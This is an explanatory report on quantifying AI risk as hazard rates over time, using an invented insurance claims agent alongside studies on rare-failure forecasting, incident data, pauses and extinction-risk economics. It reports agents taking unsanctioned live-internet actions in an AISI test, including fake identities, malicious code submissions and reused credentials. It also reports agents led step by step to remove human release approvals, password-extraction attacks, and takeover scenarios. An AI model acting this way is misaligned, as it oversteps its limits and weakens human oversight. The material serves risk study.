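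The last row is the closest to a period hazard. An error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of 20, so if the forecast is 0.4 percent a month, the true figure could be 0.02 percent or 8 percent. Forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. Since the average error was much larger than that, some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. The line's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases and the bell curve's in 72 percent, and a low forecast gives a developer false confidence.

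A model can give the same dangerous advice in many wordings, and one specific sentence covers only one of them. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They excluded substances for which a test query already failed at least half the time. For the rest, their forecasts of whether any query in the larger set would fail that often were right in 75 percent of cases.

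They also tried the method on ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no tested prompt has pushed that probability above one half, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does with open-ended requests.

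One of their experiments tested whether forecasts could identify which of two attack-writing models, one cheap and one expensive, would find the most effective attack on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time. The insurance company's long-run leak rates, 0.4 and 0.2 percent, differ by a factor of two. On this evidence, a forecast of this kind can't reliably show which is lower.

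### When the tail bends

The straight line can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the worst of 2,050 prompts was about 60 times as likely to produce an offensive word as they had forecast from 250 others.

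They trace the error to three causes. The first is noise from fitting a line to a handful of points, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The second is curvature in the tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third is that deployment may include a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test happens to lack, which makes the forecast too low, sometimes by a lot. The effect of noise differs between models only in scale, but the other two causes depend on the model, so two deployments with identical forecasts can have quite different hazards.

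A better forecasting method won't help if the common inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model during training. They repeatedly split a large pool of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

In their main experiment, a small language model is told never to reveal a password and is then given prompts meant to extract it. About one prompt in 300 is an especially strong attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by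 a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where an agent crosses a grid and must avoid traps that appear in about one layout in 700. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, compared with a factor of 15 when the agent was simply trained to perform better. After a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

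A model can also become more predictable by leaking more often. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out their safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a risk score. They also checked whether the trained models had just learned to leak later in the response, where the score would miss it. In 8,064 longer responses, the trained model never leaked the password, while an untrained model leaked it 388 times, including 170 times only after the first word or word fragment.

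On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The method also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so it is useful mainly when a developer will need many forecasts later.

### Building the hazard from its parts

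Some harms are too rare or too dangerous to test from start to finish. The nuclear industry had this problem with reactor accidents and addressed it with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break an accident into the steps that lead to it, estimate the probability of each step from tests, records or expert judgement, and multiply the probabilities.

For plan B, the insurance company might consider leaks that begin with a claim form containing hidden instructions to the agent. All of the following figures are invented.

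| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Malicious forms received per month | 2 |
| Chance that the agent follows the instructions | 5% |
| Chance that the permission system fails to stop it | 10% |
| Chance that monitoring misses it | 20% |

The product is 0.002, or 0.2 percent a month, which is plan B's long-run rate. Breaking the problem into steps helps because the company can test the second step a thousand times in an afternoon, but would have to wait decades to see enough real leaks to estimate the rate directly.

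The errors multiply too. Suppose each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, with 90 percent confidence, and the errors are independent and roughly log-normal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale). The product could then be wrong by a factor of 3^√4, or nine, so it ranges from 0.02 to 1.8 percent a month. Because this range extends much further above the central estimate of 0.2 percent than below it, the average over the whole distribution is about 0.5 percent. The average is the right figure for the chance of a leak next month. By its central estimate, plan B is half as risky as plan A, but by its average it is slightly riskier, provided that A's 0.4 percent is well established.

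The other danger is treating steps as independent when they share a cause. An attacker who has found a way around the permission system may well know how to avoid the monitoring. If that raises the chance that monitoring misses the leak from 20 to 80 percent, the hazard is 0.8 percent a month instead of 0.2.

Models of criminal misuse work in the same way, and analysts can use them to estimate marginal risk directly. They estimate the probability of each step twice, once for attackers without the AI system and once for attackers with it. If the system doubles a hacker's chance of writing working malware and doesn't affect the other steps, each attempt is twice as likely to succeed. If it also triples the number of people able to try, successful attacks rise sixfold. The hardest part is converting a test score into one of these estimates. Experts have to use judgement, because a system that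 solves 60 percent of the problems on a hacking benchmark doesn't give a real attacker a 60 percent chance of completing any given step.

### Revising the estimate during use

Once an agent is running, every month adds evidence. A simple Bayesian method treats the starting estimate as if it were past experience. Suppose the company gives its 0.4 percent a month the same weight as one leak observed in 250 months of similar use. After a year without a leak, the estimate is 1/262, or 0.38 percent. If there was one leak during the year, it is 2/262, or 0.76 percent. A quiet year is very weak evidence that an agent is safe, while a single leak nearly doubles the estimate. (If the company had been more confident at the start, with ten leaks in 2,500 months, one leak would move the estimate only to 0.44 percent.)

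This method learns only from leaks, which are rare. Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose CENTRY, a system that updates its risk estimates after every interaction. CENTRY observes an AI system's inputs and outputs and uses them to infer three hidden risk levels, one each for the system's data, hardware and model. Before each interaction, it calculates how likely each possible response is. Afterwards, it measures how unexpected the actual response was, revises the three risk levels and restricts any component whose level is too high.

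CENTRY's worked example is an assistant that answers doctors' questions about combining medicines. The assistant normally cites a source or advises a review, and CENTRY puts the chance of a confident answer that does neither at 4 percent. Such an answer has a surprise value of −ln(0.04), or 3.2, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.5. After it appears, CENTRY's revised estimate for the data risk is a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The probability that the risk variable is above zero is therefore 97.7 percent, and CENTRY uses this as the data's risk rating. CENTRY then requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer, and predicts that this will lower the rating to 2 percent.

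Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers, and the equation that makes the rating fall, for illustration. The 97.7 percent is the probability that an abstract variable is above zero, not a hazard rate, so it can't be compared with another deployment's chance of harming a patient in a given month.

Banerjee and Raju prove that the chance of the true risk exceeding its limit is at most the probability that the rating is above its threshold plus the probability that the rating is within its threshold while the true risk is too high. CENTRY can keep the first probability low by intervening, but estimating the second requires audits or known outcomes. To check the ratings, they suggest deliberately damaging one component, such as the data, and seeing whether the corresponding rating rises while the others stay the same. Until somebody has done this for a particular deployment, CENTRY's ratings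 are more useful as an alarm than as a way to rank systems.

### Incident counts and exposure

A company choosing between established products needs to know how many runs each has completed as well as how many incidents were reported, because the incident counts alone are consistent with either ranking. Suppose agent X has 12 reported leaks in 40 million runs and agent Y has 3 in 1 million (all figures invented). X's rate is 0.3 per million runs (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.52) and Y's is 3 (0.6 to 8.8). The intervals don't overlap, so X is clearly safer per run, despite having four times as many reported leaks.

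Public databases of AI incidents generally don't include how much people used each system. They also miss many incidents. Banerjee and Raju note that these databases depend on voluntary submissions and public reports, and that studies of two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, found many cases linked to the United States and less visibility for harms in the Global South. The number of entries for a system therefore depends on its hazard, its exposure and the attention it gets. A famous chatbot can have more entries than an obscure one that is more dangerous. The databases still help analysts learn how systems fail, which they need to know when listing the steps in a risk assessment.

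The hazard of driverless taxis is easier to estimate than that of most AI systems because their exposure has an obvious unit, the mile, but the worst harms still take a very long time to measure. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before we could say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher.

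Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to establish a difference in their rate. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles. Its rate is 0.8 per million miles, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.09. If human drivers have 2 per million, the fleet's injury crash rate is clearly lower. Its death rate may not be lower by the same ratio, and if losses are heavy-tailed, a few severe crashes may do more harm than all the others combined.

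Estimating the human crash rate takes as much care as estimating the fleet's. Police records miss unreported crashes, while the sensors on the fleet's taxis record nearly every crash. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the true human rate in this example is 3 per million miles rather than 2. The two rates also have to come from similar roads. City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, so a fleet that works only in cities will look worse than it should against a national average.

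### Ten runs out of 122

A rate can be hard to estimate even when the number of runs is known, as a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions.

Agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. Counting actions instead of runs gives a higher rate, 19 in 122 runs or 0.16 per run, but the actions were clustered. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18 runs instead of 10. An agent that had overstepped once was apparently more likely to do it again, so runs are the better unit for counting how often trouble starts.

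The runs weren't independent either. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, one agent left account credentials behind, and agents in later runs found and reused them. If this made the 122 runs equivalent to 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 3.6 and 17.8 percent.

The 8.2 percent is also an average over seven models, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Ranking the models would require knowing how many runs each one had and how many of those runs involved an unsanctioned action. For example, 17 actions in three runs would be weaker evidence of a high rate per run than 17 actions in nine.

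None of these figures is the hazard of an ordinary deployment. AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber misuse, to measure what the models could do. The figures also count attempts rather than harm. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. No run got such code accepted, but by the rule of three the success rate could still be up to about 2.5 percent per run. That limit applies only to projects whose reviewers are as alert as this one.

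## Adding periods together

Once the insurance company has a hazard for every month up to its horizon, it can add them up and compare the plans' whole profiles. Sometimes one plan is safer than another whatever the horizon, but otherwise the company has to decide how far ahead to look, because the ranking depends on it.

### Safer at every date

Plans C and D are two more invented plans for the claims agent. Plan C has a leak hazard of 0.2 percent a month, except in month 13, when the vendor swaps in a new model and the hazard is 1.5 percent. Plan D is plan B with a worse start. Its hazard is 1.0 percent a month for the first six months, while staff set up the permission system, and 0.2 percent a month after that. Plan A still has a constant hazard of 0.4 percent a month.

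| Cumulative hazard after | Plan A | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| 12 months | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| 13 months | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.074 |
| 24 months | 0.096 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| 60 months | 0.240 | 0.133 | 0.168 |

C's cumulative hazard is below A's at every date, including those between the rows. Because P = 1 − e^(−H) rises with H, a leak is less likely under C whether the company keeps its agent for one month or sixty. The condition for this is

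H_C(t) ≤ H_A(t) for every t up to the longest horizon under consideration.

Statisticians call it stochastic dominance. Anybody who would rather have a leak later than sooner will also prefer C, however much more an early leak would cost them. (The comparison still assumes that a leak does the same damage under both plans and that both agents are equally useful.)

A stronger condition is that C's hazard rate is no higher than A's at any date. A plan that meets this condition also meets the weaker one, because adding up smaller numbers gives a smaller total. The reverse doesn't hold. In month 13, C's hazard is nearly four times A's, but by then C's total is 0.024 lower than A's, and the new model narrows that gap by only 0.011.

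The difference matters if the company can change plans partway through. Suppose it has run C for a year without a leak and has three months left on its contract. Over those three months C would add 0.019 to the cumulative hazard and A would add 0.012, so the company should switch to A if switching is easy, or ask the vendor to postpone the new model. If C's hazard rate were lower at every date, the company would never have a reason to switch.

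### Profiles that cross

Neither A nor D is safer at every horizon, just as with A and B. D's monthly hazard is 0.006 higher than A's for the first six months, so its cumulative hazard is 0.036 higher by then. D's monthly hazard is then 0.002 lower than A's, so the two totals are equal 18 months later, at month 24. After one year, the chance of a leak is 4.7 percent under A and 6.9 percent under D. After five years, it is 21.3 percent under A and 15.5 percent under D.

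The company may not know its horizon. Suppose the contract will last either one year or five. D then has the lower overall chance of a leak if the probability of the five-year contract is above about 28 percent. (Discounting later leaks would raise that figure.)

The crossing date depends much more on D's long-run rate than on its starting rate. Plan B, which starts at 0.9 percent instead of 1.0, overtakes A only three months earlier than D does. But if D's long-run rate turns out to be 0.3 percent instead of 0.2, the crossing moves from month 24 to month 42. Above 0.33 percent, D is no longer safer than A over five years. The company will therefore learn most from evidence about the later months, which is also the hardest to get before signing.

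If staff can set up D's permissions on dummy files while A handles the real claims, the company could run A for six months and then switch to D. Its cumulative hazard over five years would be 0.024 + 0.108 = 0.132, or a 12.4 percent chance of a leak, which is lower than under either plan alone. This won't work if mistakes in the permission system show up only on real claims.

### Uncertain rates and shared flaws

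Adding the same monthly hazard sixty times is correct only if the company learns nothing about the next month's hazard from a month without an incident. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of being sound, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a month, and a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that raises its hazard to 3.1 percent. Its average hazard is 0.4 percent a month, the same as plan A's.

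| | Rate known to be 0.4% | Rate either 0.1% or 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak in the first month | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a leak in five years | 21.3% | 13.7% |
| Monthly hazard after five years without a leak | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Expected leaks in five years, if the agent keeps running | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The five-year chance of a leak is 5.8 percent for a sound agent and 84.4 percent for a flawed one, with a weighted average of 13.7 percent. Using the starting hazard for every month gives 21.3 percent, which is too high. A flawed agent will probably leak early, so each month without a leak makes it more likely that the agent is sound. The monthly hazard therefore falls from 0.40 percent at the start to 0.32 percent after a year without a leak and 0.15 percent after five. Adding these falling hazards over the five years gives an H of 0.147, which the formula converts to the correct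 13.7 percent.

The lower figure doesn't make the uncertain agent a safe choice. If the company patches each leak without finding the flaw, it should expect as many leaks as under plan A, with more than three-quarters of them coming from the one case in ten where the agent is flawed. A leak in the first month would raise the probability of a flaw from 10 to 78 percent. The company can benefit from the uncertainty only if it is ready to drop the agent at that point.

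A flaw shared by many copies causes a different error. Suppose 50 insurers run plan A's agent. If their leaks are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one insurer has a leak in a given month, and less than one chance in a trillion that ten or more do. If every leak instead comes from a single flaw, and an attacker who finds it uses it on all 50 insurers at once, the chance of any leak in a given month falls to 0.4 percent, but any leak hits all 50. The expected number of leaks is 0.2 a month in both cases.

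The two cases are identical for one insurer but very different for a regulator or a company that reinsures all 50. The sum of the individual hazards is not enough to tell which case applies.

### Simulating how failures spread

Months can also depend on each other because faults persist. A Markov chain is a simple way to model this. Each month the system is in one of several states, and fixed probabilities govern its moves between them. Suppose (invented figures again) that an agent's permissions are either in order or faulty:

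| Permissions this month | Chance of a leak | Chance that the permissions change state |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 0.1% | 2% (somebody introduces a fault) |
| Faulty | 10% | 50% (somebody fixes the fault) |

The agent starts with correct permissions, so its hazard in the first month is 0.1 percent. The hazard rises to 0.30 percent in the second month and 0.37 percent in the third, then settles at 0.42 percent. Testers who examined only a fresh installation and applied its hazard to all 60 months would estimate the five-year chance of a leak at 5.8 percent, while the Markov chain gives 22 percent.

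Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes Markov chains for estimating what happens when AI takes over one stage of a longer process. An AI system might make partial failures rarer and still add a small chance of going straight from normal operation to a major failure. For quantities such as costs and delays, Perrier uses copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions into one. With a copula, an analyst can change how often two stages fail together without changing how often each fails. Two stages that each fail in 5 percent of months will both fail in 0.25 percent of months if they are independent, and in 5 percent if they always fail together. A computer then draws an outcome for every stage, combines the outcomes into a total loss, and repeats this many times to build a distribution of total losses.

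Few AI systems have been running long enough to supply the distributions, so Perrier borrows them from similar technology. In a warehouse, the time an AI-driven robot takes to pick goods could be drawn from the known distribution for older machines with probability 1 − ε, and from a second distribution that allows extreme delays with probability ε. Until the warehouse has its own data, somebody has to choose ε by judgement. The estimated chance of a disaster depends heavily on that choice, and running the simulation more times won't make the choice more accurate.

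### Harm at the end of a chain of requests

Dependence also arises within a single task. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether users can lead AI agents into harmful actions through a series of ordinary office requests. The benchmark has 157 chains of up to 20 requests, and the agent's changes to files persist from one request to the next. In one chain, the user asks the agent to list some files, explain the company's procedure for releasing software, and raise a testing requirement from 80 to 90 percent. The user then mentions a deadline and finally asks the agent to change or remove the rule that a human must approve each release. An automated check then examines the file, regardless of what the agent said about it.

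Across nine models, the agent made the harmful change in 44.4 percent of 1,403 judged cases. The rate ranged from 20.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

The unit to add over is the whole chain of requests, because the benchmark checks for harm only at the risky ones. A 44.4 percent failure rate on a ten-request chain is mathematically equivalent to a constant hazard of 5.9 percent per request, but it would be a mistake to spread the rate over individual requests this way. To get a monthly hazard, a company would also need to know how often its users attempt a chain like this, which no benchmark can measure.

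Some of the results suggest that earlier requests affect later ones. Failure was less common when the harmful request came first than when it came between the third and tenth turns. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 23.1 percent of cases overall but in 72 percent of the "slow-boil" chains, which escalate gradually. These differences are at best suggestive, because chains with different timing also contain different scenarios. Comparing models on the same chains gives cleaner evidence. After the first harmful request, Claude Haiku 4.5 became more cautious, making about 0.5 fewer file writes per turn than before, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made slightly more. A single per-request rate would misdescribe both models because their behavior changed during the chains.

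The ranking of the models also depends on the unclear cases, where a file had changed but the check could not establish whether the change was harmful. Bisconti and colleagues don't count these as failures. If they did, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate would rise to 43 percent and GPT-5.3 Codex's to 31 percent, which would be the lowest of the nine models.

Different models can share a weakness too. On the chains about loss of control, such as the one about release approvals, six of the nine models failed every time and the other three failed at least 70 percent of the time. A company that used a second vendor's agent as a backup would get little protection against this kind of request.

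### Monthly ceilings

The insurance company's limit of 1 percent a month allows a 45 percent chance of a leak over five years.

The preferred long-run policy in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is a limit on the existential risk that each AI company may incur, for example 1 percent a month. Outside assessors with access to the company would estimate the risk, and the government would enforce the limit. By the same arithmetic, if three companies each incur a risk of 1 percent a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.54), or about 42 percent.

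This is close to what the AI Futures Project intended. As an example, it supposed that regulation could reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent, and calculated that three companies would then each average about 1 percent risk a month. It calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

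The 42 percent could be too low or too high. If development slows under the limit and takes 30 months, the limit allows 59 percent. If the assessors underestimate every company's risk by a factor of three, 18 months allow 80 percent. But the sum treats the three companies as separate sources of danger. If the only danger were a flaw shared by all three that would cause one catastrophe at one moment, the combined hazard would be 1 percent a month instead of 3, and the total would be about 16 percent.

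To keep the total risk across three separate companies below 10 percent over 18 months, each company would have to limit its risk to about 0.2 percent a month.

### Pauses and safety knowledge

A pause gives safety researchers more time but also leaves the current model in use for longer. Gan weighs these effects with an equation for the hazard at each moment, which in simplified notation is

hazard = (a + b × v) × e^(−K).

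Here a is the state hazard per month of running a model at the current capability, b is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is how fast capability is rising. K is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising K by 0.69 halves the hazard of the current model and, in the basic version of the equation, of every later model. During a pause v is zero, so only the state hazard continues.

The 75 percent case covers the 18 months from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and three-quarters of the total accumulates in the last three months.

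These inputs are scenario judgements in a working paper. The AI Futures Project gave the figures of 18 months and 75 percent only "for the sake of example", and Gan chose the shape of the curve. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with far lower median estimates, of 5 to 10 percent, for the risk as each survey defined it.

Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, continues safety research at its usual rate, and then follows the same path as before.

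| | Full speed | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard during the pause | – | 0.018 |
| Hazard afterwards | 1.386 | 0.493 |
| Total | 1.386 | 0.511 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 40% |

Waiting adds little risk because the first model's state hazard is only 0.00235 a month. In return, a year of research raises K by 1.03, which cuts later hazard by nearly two-thirds.

The 40 percent is also an input. It is the AI Futures Project's guess for a regime of limited risk, which Gan represents as a 12-month pause. Gan then solves for how productive safety research must be for the pause to come out at 40 percent, and finds that each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The table can't be evidence that a pause works, because Gan chose the research productivity to produce that result.

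The equation is more useful for showing when a pause would help. If K grows by m a month, the hazard still ahead is A, and the hazard of standing still is w, a short pause saves about

m × A − w

per month. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. It would be positive even if research removed only about 0.2 percent of later hazard a month, so the case for an early pause doesn't need anything like the fitted productivity. Late in the process the balance changes. By month 15.9 the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the hazard lies ahead, that pausing with the usual amount of safety research makes things worse.

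Starting the pause later can still be better than starting it immediately. In another version, the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of the early knowledge is useless by the end. If the lab also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, the best time to start is month 9.2. The probability of catastrophe then falls by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. The gain from waiting is fairly small, and a lab that waited too long would lose much more.

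All of this assumes that the lab resumes at its old speed. Computing power would probably keep growing during a pause, so the lab could move faster afterwards. This speedup makes an early pause slightly helpful in Gan's scenario, even if safety research achieves nothing. The pause adds 0.028 of hazard, but the lab then spends less time with the most dangerous models before the period ends, which removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The gain could shrink or become a loss if step hazard does rise with speed.

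### Ceilings when safety research is weak

Gan also tests a ceiling of 0.0492 a month on the three companies' combined hazard, or about 1.6 percent each. When the hazard reaches the ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The results depend on how productive that research is compared with the fitted value.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with the ceiling | Delay |
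|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 75% | 64.5% | 12 months |
| Half | 75% | 81.6% | 25 months |
| A quarter | 75% | 95.1% | 52 months |

With weak research, the ceiling makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab spends so long at a moderate hazard that it accumulates more risk than it would have in a short, very dangerous sprint. This is another case of the crossing problem, in which the slower path ends with a lower hazard but a higher total risk.

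The reversal depends on what Gan holds constant. In the table, Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent for every level of productivity. If the models' unprotected hazards stay constant instead, halving the productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. Even then, the delay is almost 33 months, and Gan allows only 12 because a longer delay might let a rival catch up. This model doesn't include the rival's own choices.

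A lab can meet the same ceiling with much less total risk by doing safety research first. It spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. At the fitted productivity, this lab's chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for the lab that also complies with the rule but slows down only when it reaches the ceiling.

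If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Without protection, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so K must reach at least 4.05. That takes 17.2 months at the fitted productivity, even with all computing power devoted to safety research. At half that productivity it takes more than 34 months, but the 18-month path plus a year's delay allows only 30.

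Even when a lab can keep to both, the ceiling alone guarantees little, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months allows a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. A limit on cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly. To cap the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the limit would be 0.105, which a lab running at Gan's monthly ceiling would reach in just over two months.

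## Weighing benefits against accumulated hazard

So far the insurance company has compared plans as if they were equally useful. If one agent earns more than another, the company may reasonably accept a higher hazard from it, but it needs a way to decide how much higher.

### The net value of a deployment

Suppose a deployment brings a steady benefit of v a year until a terminal harm ends it. The harm has a hazard of λ a year and causes a loss of L in addition to the benefits it cuts off. Gains and losses count for less the later they come, at a discount rate of ρ a year. If ρ is 3 percent, a pound due in a year counts for about 97 pence today.

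In a short stretch Δt starting at time t, a running deployment earns vΔt and has a chance λΔt of incurring L, so on average it gains (v − λL)Δt. It is still running with probability e^(−λt), and discounting multiplies the gain by e^(−ρt). Adding up all the stretches gives the net value:

V = (v − λL) / (ρ + λ).

The hazard sets the expected yearly loss in the numerator. It also appears in the denominator, where it works like an extra discount rate because later benefits arrive only if the deployment lasts long enough to produce them.

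In an invented example, a fast deployment produces 10 units of benefit a year with a hazard of 2 percent a year, and a cautious one produces 7 units with a hazard of 0.5 percent.

| Discount rate | Loss L | Value of the fast deployment | Value of the cautious deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 333 | 467 |
| 3% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 0 | 83 | 67 |
| 3% | 100 | 160 | 186 |

With no extra loss, the fast and cautious deployments tie at a discount rate of 3 percent. A company with a lower discount rate prefers the cautious deployment, which lasts 200 years on average, compared with 50 for the fast one. An extra loss of 100 raises the discount rate at which they tie to 6 percent.

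Hardly any company plans 200 years ahead, so the sum can be stopped after T years, which multiplies V by 1 − e^(−(ρ + λ)T). With a loss of 100 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the fast deployment is worth 35 over five years and the cautious one 30. The cautious one is worth more only if the horizon is longer than about 37 years.

The formula also assumes that the harm is terminal. If the company can repair the damage and carry on, the hazard drops out of the denominator and V = (v − λL)/ρ. The fast deployment is then worth 267 and the cautious one 217, and the loss would have to exceed 200 before the cautious one won. (If the benefits grow at a rate of ρ + λ or more, the sum for a terminal harm has no limit.)

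To use any of these formulas, the company has to express v and L in the same units. This is awkward for leaked records and much harder for deaths.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to weigh AI's benefits against the accumulated risk of the largest possible loss, human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk humanity should accept for faster growth. He supposes that each year society runs advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but also carries a small chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI and, if humanity survives, keeps the new level of consumption forever.

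Jones measures the loss by the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the multiple is about 6. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

hazard × value of a year of life < growth rate.

At a hazard of 1 percent and growth of 10 percent, society should stop when the multiple reaches 10. The multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and being alive to enjoy it matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

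| Curvature γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, the stopping point is 5, which is below today's 6, so society should not start, whichever of these curvatures is right. Jones says both hazards are "completely made up". The discount rate makes no difference in this model because consumption rises immediately and the gain and the loss last equally long.

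In a second model, society faces a single extinction risk when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

At γ = 2, today's average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest possible wellbeing, so even infinite consumption adds little. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, adds far more. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they are measured in the same units as the risk.

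Jones leaves out safety research, though such research might make it best to wait. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly returned choices that were only locally best, and that the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

### How much survival is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter conclusions. They compare a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year with one where AI takes over the key decisions and growth is much faster. The table gives their results for a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth under AI. They consider a curvature of 1.5 realistic.

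| Form of the extinction risk | Limit at curvature 1 | Limit at curvature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with some probability | 45% | 0.28% |
| Certain, at a known date | No sooner than 42 years | No sooner than 196 years |
| Hazard that rises with consumption towards a ceiling | Ceiling of 1.7% a year | Ceiling of 0.009% a year |

They also model a risk that rises without limit, in which the hazard is ε × ln(C), where C is consumption and ε measures how dangerous growth is. If consumption starts at 1 and grows exponentially at rate g, the hazard rises linearly, and the cumulative hazard after t years is εgt²/2. With an invented ε of 0.001 and growth of 30 percent, the chance of extinction is 1.5 percent after ten years and 78 percent after a hundred. At a curvature of 1.5 or more, their planner rejects this AI unless ε is practically zero.

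That verdict depends on the assumption that nobody reduces the hazard as it grows. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that ignores the side effects of growth and whose values people can no longer correct. If people could still correct the AI, it would probably respond to the danger, and the hazard might then stop rising.

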